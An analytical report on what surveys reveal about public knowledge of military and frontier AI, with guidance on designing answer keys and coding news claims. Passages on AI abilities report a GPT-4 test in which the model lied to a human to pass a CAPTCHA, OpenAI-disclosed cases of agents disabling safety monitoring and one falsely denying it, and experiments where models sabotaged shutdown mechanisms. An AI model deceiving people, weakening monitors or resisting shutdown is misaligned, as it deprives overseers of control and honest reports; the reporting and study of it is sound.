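The link between stories and support for regulation is also unclear. In India, 57% said that portrayals in popular culture had influenced their thinking about whether to regulate these weapons, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France. In Japan, 51% were unsure. The article concludes that most French respondents reported an influence, but its own figure is 39%. Most of the written comments about regulation favoured it, and only one of the 510 Indian respondents clearly opposed it. But many supporters of regulation did not mention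 popular culture, and Bode and colleagues say that they can't judge how much it affected people's views. They interpreted the answers qualitatively and did not test statistically whether people who knew a particular story were more likely to want regulation.

The survey is also almost four years old. It predates Operation Spiderweb, Russia's use of the V2U and the published accounts of the Lavender system, so it can't show what people know about any of them.

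### Near misses in recent polls

Several American polls from 2025 and 2026 come close to asking about facts. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, reports the closest. In that February 2026 poll, 75% of respondents said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, with little difference between Democrats (77%) and Republicans (73%). Dario Amodei said much the same about deadly weapons when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

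Whether a system is reliable "enough" is partly a value judgement, even though its error rate is a fact. The statement also doesn't specify a system or task. The US Navy evidently considers Phalanx reliable enough to fire at incoming missiles without approval for each shot, but that isn't evidence about software that looks for militants in a city. The statement therefore can't be marked true or false in an answer key. A better item would be "An American air-defence system has shot down friendly aircraft by mistake", which is true.

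In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults for forecasts about AI. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 41% said that AI tools will help detect military threats, and 38% that they will improve the quality of national intelligence. Someone who knows that armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence may still doubt that it will improve the results, so the low figures may reflect doubt about the benefits rather than ignorance of current use. Asking whether armed forces use AI for this purpose today would distinguish the two.

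Another poll used the word "believe" to ask about a preference. One question in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, begins "Do you believe AI weapons should ever be allowed" and then describes weapons that decide by themselves when to take a human life. Of 2,200 adults, 57% disagreed, 29% agreed and 14% were not sure. The question did not ask whether such weapons exist.

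The same month, YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) covered opinion on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It found that 44% of Americans would let AI companies restrict military use of their tools, while 25% would let the military use them any way it wants. The article also reports facts about the respondents, such as the 22% who use AI regularly, but not how many knew which uses Anthropic had refused.

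None of these results can be compared with the record on whether autonomous weapons exist, have been used, or are legal. A question about legality would also have to name a country or treaty, because the Pentagon's directive shows only what American policy allows.

### "Cannot assess" in nine countries

In the 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people could answer "cannot assess" when asked to rate each of six military uses of AI. According to the study's supplement, this answer was most common in France (28.5%) and least common in China (6.6%) and Taiwan (7.2%). The supplement describes these figures as the share of people who rated none of the six uses, but that can't be right. In France, 734 of the 1,000 respondents rated the use of AI to analyse satellite images, so at most 26.6% could have rated none. The published figures are much closer to the average share of people who answered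 "cannot assess" for a single use. Across all nine countries, 1,097 of the 9,000 respondents (about 12%) rated none of the uses.

The supplement also lists how many people answered each of the other questions, so readers can check whether military AI was unusually hard to judge. The table gives the average share of people who chose "cannot assess" or, in a few cases, skipped the item.

| Country | Six military uses of AI | Four benefits of AI in general | "Machines should never" decide on life and death without human control |
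|---|---|---|---|
| France | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| Germany | 23% | 16% | 7% |
| Italy | 23% | 17% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 22% | 20% | 7% |
| United States | 21% | 18% | 7% |
| Spain | 19% | 13% | 4% |
| Finland | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Taiwan | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| China | 9% | 7% | 5% |

Most of the uncertainty also appears in answers about AI in general. French respondents were also the least willing to judge general claims, such as that AI will bring economic growth. The gap in uncertainty between military and general items is about 8 percentage points in France and Germany, under 3 in Britain and the United States, and close to zero in Finland. Almost everyone answered the moral statement about machines and killing, which suggests the type of question matters at least as much as the subject.

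Whether people gave a rating also depended on their attitudes. Older people, women and people with less education were more likely to rate none of the six uses, which could reflect less knowledge or less confidence. However, people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle, saw fewer benefits in AI or had less trust in the major powers were also more likely to rate none. A person who considers AI weapons immoral may refuse to say how "appropriate" it is for AI to pick targets for air strikes, even if they know a great deal about this use. Jungherr and colleagues take the missing ratings as a sign that people have not yet formed strong views, which concerns their opinions rather than their knowledge.

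About 91% of Chinese respondents rated the average military use of AI, but they could do so without knowing whether any army had tried it. The low rate of "cannot assess" answers in China is therefore as compatible with a confidently wrong public as with a well-informed one.

An older poll shows a similar pattern. In December 2020, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries whether they supported the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% were not sure. France (30%) and Japan (29%) had the largest shares of unsure respondents, according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*. French respondents have been unusually hesitant in three surveys with different questions. They may know less about the subject or be more willing to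 admit doubt, and only a test with right and wrong answers could show which.

### Wrong beliefs and unasked questions

Claims that the public is wrong about military AI are currently based on assumptions. For example, a campaign page, *Myths vs. Fact* (2025), lists "Autonomous weapons systems don't exist yet" among the biggest misconceptions about AI in war. This reflects what campaigners think people get wrong. The belief may be common, but the list doesn't show how many people hold it.

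It is also unclear whether everyone who holds this belief is mistaken. Bächle and Bareis write that weapons "completely beyond human control" are still largely a conceptual possibility, so the belief is roughly right under that definition and wrong under the Pentagon's. Experts' figures can mislead in the same way. Bode (2020) wrote in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms* that states already used more than 130 systems that can autonomously track targets. Some of these systems may not be able to attack the targets they track, so the figure can't be used as a count of autonomous weapons.

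The lack of evidence matters in the debate over banning autonomous weapons. Under the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, people remain protected by the "dictates of public conscience", among other principles, where no treaty rule applies. Campaigners cite the Ipsos polls to argue that autonomous weapons offend that conscience. Bode and colleagues question how much weight the polls can carry when so many people seem uncertain about the subject. Their doubt is reasonable, but it does not show that the public is misinformed. Someone who knows nothing about existing weapons can also think that a machine should never decide to kill.

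Even two of the statements from the answer key would provide better evidence than any of these polls. As an illustration, suppose that researchers ask 1,000 people whether each of these is true or false, with "not sure" as a third option:

1. No weapon in service can fire unless a person approves each shot.
2. Public evidence shows that AI now routinely chooses and kills people with no human decision.

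Both are false. Believing the first underestimates what weapons do alone, and believing the second exaggerates it. The figures below are invented.

| Answers | People | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "False" to both | 220 | Right about both |
| "True" only to statement 1 | 180 | Underestimation |
| "True" only to statement 2 | 250 | Exaggeration |
| "True" to both | 60 | Yes-saying or carelessness, because the statements conflict |
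| "Not sure" about one or both, and "true" to neither | 290 | Uninformed about at least one |

From these results, researchers could say that exaggeration was somewhat more common than underestimation on these two claims, and that more people were unsure than made either error. They would also need to measure respondents' confidence and give half the sample reversed versions of the statements. Two statements are too few to measure how much people know about military AI in general, but they would show whether the supposed myth about autonomous weapons is widespread.

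## What publics know about frontier AI

Surveys on frontier AI come closer to testing knowledge than surveys on military AI do, because several have asked questions with right and wrong answers. Most of them covered only the United States. Some of their answer keys were incomplete from the start and others have gone out of date, so an answer the researchers marked wrong is sometimes a reasonable belief.

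### What people think AI is

A question about "AI" tests little if respondents are picturing different technologies. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults from a probability panel to name the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%). Others included robots and science fiction, such as *The Terminator* (8%), images and videos (7%), generative AI and large language models (6%), and search engines (3%). These answers can't be right or wrong, but far more Americans evidently picture software than robots, and many will read a question about "AI" as a question about ChatGPT.

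The share of people who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026. Pew dropped a short preamble from the question that year, which may have changed some answers.

Far more Americans have heard of AI than know its technical vocabulary. Rutgers University's *Survey Reveals Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI's Rising Influence* reports that in late 2024, 90% of Americans had heard of AI, 51% recognised the term "generative AI", and 12% were familiar with "large language models". In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what LLM stands for and told them not to look it up. 34% answered correctly and 48% were not sure, which leaves about 18% who were wrong. Most of those who didn't know the answer said so, so on this item the public was more uninformed than misinformed. However, the item is a poor measure of beliefs about what AI can do, because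 someone may use a chatbot every day and know its strengths and faults well without having seen the abbreviation.

### Overall scores: the National AI Opinion Monitor

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by researchers at Rutgers University, has tested factual knowledge twice. In late 2024, nearly 4,800 people classified eight statements about AI as "accurate", "inaccurate" or "not sure". Three of the statements were accurate. Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* puts 27% of respondents in a low-knowledge group (up to two correct answers), 51% in a medium group (three or four) and 23% in a high group (five or more). The high group included 29% of people with graduate degrees and 20% of those without a college degree.

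Most of the statements were false, so a person could reach the high group without knowing anything. The table shows the scores that four ways of answering without knowledge would produce.

| Way of answering | Correct answers out of 8 | Knowledge group |
|---|---|---|
| "Inaccurate" to everything | 5 | High |
| "Accurate" to everything | 3 | Medium |
| "Not sure" about everything | 0 | Low |
| Tossing a coin between "accurate" and "inaccurate" | 4 on average | High 36% of the time, medium 49%, low 14% |

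Someone who dismisses every claim about AI therefore scores higher than someone who believes every claim. People who answered by tossing a coin would also reach the high group more often than the real respondents did. Many respondents probably chose "not sure", which earned no points, and some of the false statements were convincing, so this result doesn't mean the public knows less than someone guessing at random.

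Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, the researchers asked 5,154 adults to judge 12 statements, and the average score was 48% correct. Rutgers announced the result without listing the statements or giving the share of "not sure" answers, and readers need both to interpret the 48%. If everyone judged every statement, 48% is about what guessing would produce, which would suggest that the public knows almost nothing or believes many falsehoods. If 30% of the answers were "not sure", only 22% were wrong, and people were right on more than two-thirds of the statements they judged. That would suggest that the public knows a fair amount and is cautious about the rest.

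It is also unclear how much of the score concerns frontier AI. The researchers define AI broadly, as technologies that perform tasks such as understanding language, making decisions and recognising images, so the test questions could be about face recognition or film recommendations as well as chatbots.

The 48% figure also isn't enough to tell whether knowledge has improved since 2024. The sizes of the three groups in the first survey imply an average between 33% and 55% correct, a range that includes 48%. The two surveys also used different numbers of statements, and any change in the average could come from easier or harder items.

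Comparisons between groups who took the same test are more informative. Daily users of AI, who were 27% of the 2026 sample, averaged 49%. Everyone else must therefore have averaged about 47.6%, so the gap was between one and two percentage points. The gap in confidence was much larger. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. (In late 2024 the figure for all adults was 50%.)

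Daily users and other people gave nearly the same number of correct answers, but daily users could still have given more wrong ones, because confident people may be less willing to answer "not sure". For example, if daily users chose "not sure" for 10% of the statements and other people for 30%, daily users would have answered about 41% of the statements wrong, compared with about 22% for other people. Rutgers could test this by publishing wrong and "not sure" answers separately for each group.

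### How chatbots produce answers

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank in Washington, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. Searchlight's analysis focused on attitudes, but it released the full data, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the factual questions. Of the respondents, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Far fewer gave the official answer when asked what AI is doing as it responds to a question.

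| Answer | Share | Accuracy in December 2026 | Likely direction of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | False of a model working alone; partly true of a chatbot that searches | Exaggerates reliability, understates the ability to compose new text |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned (the official answer) | 28% | True of each step; incomplete for the whole system | None |
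| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | False | Underestimation |
| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% | False | Underestimation of what AI does alone |

The shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure. If everyone had guessed blindly, each of the four options would have received about 25%. The official answer received barely more than that and the database answer far more, so many people must have found the database answer more convincing. Prediction was similarly unpopular in the survey by Battiston and colleagues, although neither result shows how many people firmly believe something else.

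Researchers often treat word prediction as the correct account of how language models produce text, and search as a wrong one. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested whether participants had followed an explanation of language models by asking how the models generate text. The correct option was "By repeatedly predicting the next most likely word", and one of the wrong ones was "By using search engines". Quinnipiac University (2025) commented alongside its April 2025 poll that models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot "are text generators, not search engines". That was already too simple, because Microsoft had launched Copilot's predecessor in 2023 as part of its search engine, Bing.

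Two developments make the answer key less certain than it looks. The first is search. When someone asks a current chatbot for yesterday's football scores, the language model writes a search request, and a separate program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then composes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A person who describes this as "looking up the answer" is right in the ordinary sense. The word "exact" is still wrong, because the model writes its own sentence and may misreport what the search found. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, makes the same distinction on a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". The card places the look-up outside the model and warns that the model's answer may not match the search result.

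Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, complicates the official answer. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further on example answers and on rewards, which may come from people's ratings or from automatic checks of whether a calculation or program is correct. This later training changes the weights, the internal numbers the model learned from the text. The model still produces one token at a time, but it favours tokens that lead to rewarded answers, and these may not be the ones that would most often come next on the internet.

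*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) counts "just autocomplete" as a misconception. Lin accepts that every call to a model consists of next-token prediction. The mistake is to treat the training objective as a complete description of a product that may also have search, other software tools and stored memory. A program can carry out the model's output as an instruction and feed the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. "Guessing the next words" accurately describes the model's part in this loop, but it wouldn't help anyone predict that the whole system can book a flight.

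The official answer is therefore still the best of the four, and the script and hidden-human options are still wrong. But researchers should not score the 45% who chose the database as plainly misinformed. Some may think that every sentence is stored ready-made in a giant file, which is false. Others may have watched a chatbot search the web and picked the closest option. Among regular users, who are the most likely to have seen a search, 44% chose the database.

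Specifying that a chatbot cannot look things up removes most of the ambiguity from questions about how it produces answers. *PatchLens* (2026), a study that adapts research methods for explaining AI to non-experts, includes test items about "a chatbot that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools". In one item, the chatbot answers a question correctly, and a wrong option is that the model found the answer in an internal database of facts. Because the item rules out searching, anyone who chooses that option is mistaken about the model itself. In another item, the chatbot confidently cites a court case that does not exist. Together, the two items can test whether people understand that correct and invented answers come from the same process.

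The Searchlight question about learning has a milder version of the problem. Only 39% chose the official answer, that AI read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles, while 33% said that programmers wrote rules for how to write, and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last option is wrong about where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but developers do train models on answers that people wrote. It would be fairer to ask what models learn most from.

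### Errors and hallucinations

Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but the question about databases did not measure trust, and people who know that databases can contain mistakes may not trust them fully. Searchlight also asked about "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a model presents as fact. About half the respondents (51%) knew that the term refers to AI making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that the AI gets overwhelmed by too many questions.

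Mishra concludes that half the public does not know AI can make things up. The question can't establish that, because it asked what the jargon term "hallucination" means. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book title may never have heard the term and may guess the wrong meaning. A true-or-false question such as "Chatbots sometimes state false information as fact" would test the belief directly.

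Other evidence suggests that only a minority of people trust AI blindly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that only 25.6% of Americans thought generative AI systems could distinguish between what is true and false, and 22.3% thought they could make the right decisions without human supervision. 48.8% at least somewhat agreed that the systems can produce reliable content. None of these statements can be clearly marked true or false. For example, whether a model that labels most claims correctly but some wrongly can "distinguish" true from false depends on what the word means. But if most people greatly overestimated AI's reliability, the figures should be much higher.

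### What AI can already do

The most direct test of beliefs about what AI can do is a survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette ran it for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Respondents were asked when AI would be able to do each of 16 actions, and chose "already can", one of three future periods, "never" or "not sure". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts 24% of respondents in a high-scoring group (12 to 16 correct), 61% in a moderate one (8 to 11) and 15% in a low one (up to 7).

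These results look better than the Rutgers ones, but the two are not directly comparable because the tests used different items. At least 85% of people got half or more of the items right here, and the average must lie between 7.8 and 11.6 out of 16. Some of the items were very easy. Many people recognised that AI can translate correctly and recommend films and products, and that it cannot experience genuine emotions or run a successful company. "High" knowledge also required 75% correct answers here but only 63% in the 2024 Rutgers survey, so the similar shares of high scorers (24% and 23%) are a coincidence.

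People did worse on two unwelcome abilities. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer knew that AI systems can act to prevent their own shutdown. Some of the other respondents may have chosen "not sure", which makes them uninformed rather than misinformed, and others may have chosen "within 2–3 years", which is much closer to the truth than "never". The evidence on shutdown was also very recent, so ordinary people had had little time to hear about it.

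The table gives answers to these six items for a survey in December 2026.

| Ability | Answer for December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend films and products | Can | Shops and streaming services have used AI for this for years |
| Translate correctly | Can, for widely spoken languages | Quality varies, so the item should name a language |
| Deceive people | Can, if "deceive" means causing someone to believe something false | Tests since 2023, and incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 |
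| Act to prevent its own shutdown | Can, as tests have shown | Experiments by Palisade Research |
| Run a successful company | Unsettled as worded | "Run" and "successful" need definitions |
| Experience genuine emotions | Drop | There is no agreed test |

The evidence on deception goes back to a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in March 2023. Outside evaluators gave the model the goal of getting a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and a researcher operated the website on the model's behalf. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test shows that a model can lie successfully, but not how often models lie when nobody has given them such a goal.

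Incidents from 2026 bear on that second question. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covers two more that the company described four days later. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory. Because the account is the company's own, a clearer survey item would be "OpenAI has reported that one of its AI agents falsely denied something it had done," which is true whatever one thinks about the agent's intentions.

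The two October cases involved weakening a monitor rather than resisting shutdown, so they do not support the shutdown item. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published better evidence in September 2025. In its experiment, models doing simple tasks on a computer were told partway through that the machine was about to shut them down. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some set-ups this happened in up to 97% of runs. The experiment shows that models can resist shutdown under test conditions, but it is weak evidence of a wish to survive, because training that rewards completed tasks could produce the same behaviour.

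The item about emotions was always the hardest to assign a correct answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience, defined to include feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The averages were higher, about 12% and 16%, because a minority in both groups considered it fairly likely. Most people therefore share the researchers' doubts. But specialists disagree even over what would count as evidence, so these opinions can't be used to decide which answer is correct.

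The phrase "Run a successful company" needs to be reworded differently. A factual version might be "An AI agent has run a business at a profit for a year with no person making decisions."

Which age group does better depends on the test. People aged 55 or over made up 47% of the high scorers in the Bryson Gillette survey, while 18-to-34-year-olds made up 36% of the low scorers. But 60% of Generation Z (the youngest adults) correctly answered YouGov's question about the abbreviation LLM, compared with 18% of baby boomers. Young people may know more of the vocabulary but judge AI's abilities less accurately, or they may have been more likely to click carelessly through a long list of items. One test is not enough to conclude that an age group is ignorant about AI.

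### "Better than humans"

Between 16 and 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel to compare AI with people. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI is better and 18% said it is worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity. Most of these answers can't be marked right or wrong, even though they look like beliefs about facts.

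One difficulty is choosing which humans to compare AI with. When YouGov asked whether AI thinks better or worse than various people, AI led high school students by 27 percentage points but college professors by only 1 and computer programmers by 2. Results in mathematics also depend on the comparison. At the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems. Only about one in ten contestants reached that gold-medal score, though a few solved all six, and the contestants were far better at mathematics than the average adult.

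The verb "think" adds a second difficulty. AI led toddlers by 45 points, so many people did not say it thinks better than a two-year-old. Some of them may believe that a machine doesn't think at all, however well it answers questions.

Respondents' comparisons of AI with public figures reflected their politics more than their knowledge of AI. Fifty-two percent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% said it was better than Joe Biden. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rank AI above Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk, while Republicans were more likely to rank it above most of the other figures.

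By December 2026, AI's record on complex mathematical reasoning was much stronger than when YouGov ran its poll in July. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by an internal model that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. These results came after the July poll, so they don't count against its answers, but a respondent to a new survey who thinks AI can only repeat existing mathematics would be underestimating it.

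The same results also show why "better than humans at reasoning" should not simply be marked "true". *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model did better than every mathematician who had tried the problems it solved, but it produced nothing useful on most of the others. Skill at proofs is also weak evidence of skill at other kinds of complex reasoning, such as planning a hospital's staffing or diagnosing a patient.

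Two narrower items would be possible to score:

1. An AI system has settled a mathematical problem that had been open for decades.
2. In OpenAI's large trial in 2026, its model made progress on most of the mathematics problems it received.

The first statement is true and the second is false. People who reject the first underestimate what AI can do, and people who accept the second overestimate how consistently it does it.

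### The direction of the errors

The clearest mistakes in these surveys are underestimates of what AI does. About a quarter of the Searchlight respondents thought that a chatbot recites prewritten lines or that a person types its answers, and a third thought that programmers had written rules for its prose. The Bryson Gillette results on deception and shutdown also suggest underestimation, though an unknown share of those respondents were merely unsure.

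Exaggerated beliefs about AI are harder to find. Someone who believed that a chatbot retrieves exact answers would overestimate its reliability, but the Wisconsin figures suggest that most people doubt AI can tell true from false. Most people also doubt that AI has feelings. A third of Americans rated AI above humans at complex reasoning, but they may be right, depending on the humans and the task.

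This evidence cannot support a general claim that the public underestimates frontier AI, because the researchers' choice of items influenced the results. A campaign group worried about deception and resistance to shutdown has good reason to ask about them, and AI has both abilities. A sponsor more worried about hype might have asked whether AI can drive safely in any weather or diagnose any illness without a doctor, and might have found that many people overestimate it. Bryson Gillette's total scores also combine items about abilities AI has with items about abilities it lacks, so they can't show whether people mostly overestimate or underestimate AI.

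The comparison largely leaves out how AI agents have performed. Neither Searchlight's factual questions nor YouGov's comparisons covered long software tasks like those in METR's tests. People who picture AI as a chatbot that answers one question at a time may well underestimate it, but this is a guess until researchers survey people about it.

### Whether using AI makes people more accurate

People who use AI often do about as well on factual questions as people who don't.

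| Test | Frequent users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 statements about AI (Rutgers, 2026) | 49% correct (daily users) | 48% (all adults) |
| How a chatbot produces an answer (Mishra, 2025 data) | 27% (regular users) | 28% (all adults) |
| What "hallucination" means (Mishra, 2025 data) | 49% (users) | 52% (non-users) |
| What LLM stands for (YouGov, 2026) | 41% (daily users) | 34% (all adults) |

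The small differences in the Searchlight data could easily be due to chance. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample but roughly 8 points when comparing users with non-users, so the 3-point difference on hallucinations is not evidence that using AI makes people less informed.

Users have a sizeable advantage only on vocabulary, and age might explain it. Younger adults are more likely to know what LLM stands for, and baby boomers are the least likely to use AI regularly. YouGov's 1,000 respondents also included only about 180 daily users. To find out whether use matters, a researcher would at least have to compare users and non-users of the same age and education.

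Frequent users rate both themselves and AI more highly than other people do. In YouGov's July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely to call it better than humans at factual knowledge, complex reasoning and creativity. They may have learned what it can do, or they may use it because they already thought highly of it. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers study, said use appears to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. The figures are also consistent with confident people taking up AI sooner. Self-ratings are a weak guide to accuracy. In the Bryson Gillette survey, only 35% of high scorers claimed a working knowledge of AI, compared with 31% of moderate scorers and 24% of low scorers. High scorers used AI about as often as adults overall, though low scorers were more likely never to have used it.

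Experience might teach people so little of what these tests cover because a chatbot's user sees the answer but not how the system produced it. Someone who asks for recipes and summaries will also never see a model prove a theorem or disable a shutdown script, and the strongest models are not sold to the public. Using a chatbot could still make people more accurate about everyday matters, such as whether it gives the same answer twice. Researchers could settle this by giving a random half of a group of non-users free access to a chatbot for several months, then testing everyone on both everyday reliability and the abilities of frontier models.

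## Measuring exaggeration in news and fiction

People rarely see AI weapons or unreleased models for themselves, so critics often blame news and films for public misconceptions about them. Researchers can use content analysis, in which coders apply written rules to texts or images and count the results, to check whether news and films exaggerate what AI does. They also need to study readers or viewers to find out whether the exaggeration changed what people believe.

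Most content analyses of AI news measure tone, which is a poor guide to accuracy. "AI drones now hunt soldiers by themselves" is alarming and "AI reads X-rays perfectly" is cheerful, but both exaggerate. *Hype or not?* (2025), a study of language in biomedical research, separates hype from exaggeration. Hype consists of value words such as "innovative" and "promising". Exaggeration makes a claim stronger than its source, for example by turning "might cause cancer" into "causes cancer". A study of AI news has to compare claims with both their source and the documented record, because a source such as a company's press release may itself be exaggerated.

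### From articles to coded claims

Researchers begin by choosing outlets, dates and search terms. Obvious search terms catch many irrelevant articles. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, some of them about Air India. They tested four automatic filters on 100 hand-labelled articles. The best filter used a language model to identify each article's three central topics, and kept 8,924 articles of the full set. Obvious terms can also miss relevant military coverage. An article about the Phalanx gun may call it "automatic" and never mention AI, so a study of autonomous weapons also needs terms such as "loitering munition" and the names of particular systems.

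If there are too many articles to code, researchers draw a random sample, preferably within each outlet and month so that one busy week doesn't dominate. If 40 newspapers print the same agency story, a study of journalists' accuracy should count it once, but a study of what readers see should count all 40 copies, ideally weighted by each newspaper's audience.

The next choice is how much text to code at a time. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) used paragraphs. A single sentence may refer to AI only by a pronoun, and people who code whole articles tend to miss relevant passages. But even a paragraph is too long for an accuracy study, because it can contain both true and false claims. Coders should therefore list each claim about what an AI system can do, or what it does without a person's approval, and use the paragraph only for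 context.

Each claim then gets one of four codes, based on what the answer key supports on the article's date. The table shows the codes for an invented article from December 2026 about a drone whose pilot selects each target on a screen.

| Claim in the article | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: "Killer drone picks its own victims" | Overstated | The pilot picks the target |
| "It keeps flying towards the chosen vehicle if jamming cuts the signal" | Accurate | The drone has terminal guidance |
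| "No army has used software to suggest targets" | Understated | The Israeli military has described such software |
| "It hits every time," says the manufacturer | Uncheckable | Nobody independent has tested it |
| "Infantry will be obsolete in five years" | Uncheckable | It is a forecast |

Coders should also record where each claim appears and who makes it. Many people read only the headline, so an overstatement there may matter more than an accurate sentence further down. A journalist who quotes a manufacturer's boast is accurately reporting what the manufacturer said, but one who repeats it without attributing it has adopted the claim. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about misleading claims for AI, has a checklist of 18 pitfalls in AI journalism that could supply more codes. The pitfalls include treating company spokespeople as neutral and reusing terms from press statements. These habits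 make exaggeration more likely, but an article can show both and still be accurate.

### Agreement between coders

If two people apply the same rules to the same claims and assign different codes, the results depend on who did the coding. Researchers therefore have at least two people code some of the claims independently. Here are invented results for 100 claims.

| | B: overstated | B: accurate | B: understated | B: uncheckable | Total for A |
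|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overstated | 18 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| A: accurate | 5 | 38 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| A: understated | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| A: uncheckable | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Total for B | 25 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

Both coders would report that 25% of the claims were overstated, but they flagged only 18 of the same claims. Overall they agree on 18 + 38 + 3 + 12 = 71 claims, and some of that agreement is luck. If they had handed out the four codes at the same rates without reading anything, they would have agreed on 0.25² + 0.50² + 0.05² + 0.20² = 0.355 of the claims. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from that level towards perfect agreement:

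κ = (0.71 − 0.355) / (1 − 0.355) = 0.55

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead. The coders disagreed on 0.29 of the claims. Shuffling all 200 codes at random would produce disagreement on 0.648 of them, so

α = 1 − 0.29 / 0.648 = 0.55

The two measures have nearly the same value here, but alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing codes. Krippendorff usually advises relying on results with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, so by that standard these coders are not ready to start.

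In the table, 16 of the 29 disagreements involve the "uncheckable" code, so the rules need a clearer standard for how much evidence makes a claim checkable. The coders should then apply the revised rules to new claims, because they will remember the old ones.

Raw percentage agreement can be misleadingly high when one code is very common. Two coders who each call 90% of claims accurate would agree on 82% by chance. A high alpha shows that coders are consistent, but they may still share the same mistaken belief.

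### What studies of AI news have measured

Fast and Horvitz collected more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and 2016. Three paid online workers judged the mood of each paragraph and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it mentioned. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the 30 years. Coverage grew sharply after 2009, and the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

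The number of paragraphs counted as expressing concern about military AI depended heavily on how many workers had to agree. The concern was that AI "kills people or leads to instabilities and warfare" through military uses. Fast and Horvitz checked every paragraph that at least one worker had marked with it and found that 81% expressed it. Requiring two votes would have removed all the mistakes but also 41% of the true cases, and requiring three would have removed 82% of the true cases. They accepted a single vote, so about a fifth of the paragraphs they counted under this concern didn't belong there. They did not check the paragraphs that no worker had marked, so the number of cases that all three workers missed is unknown.

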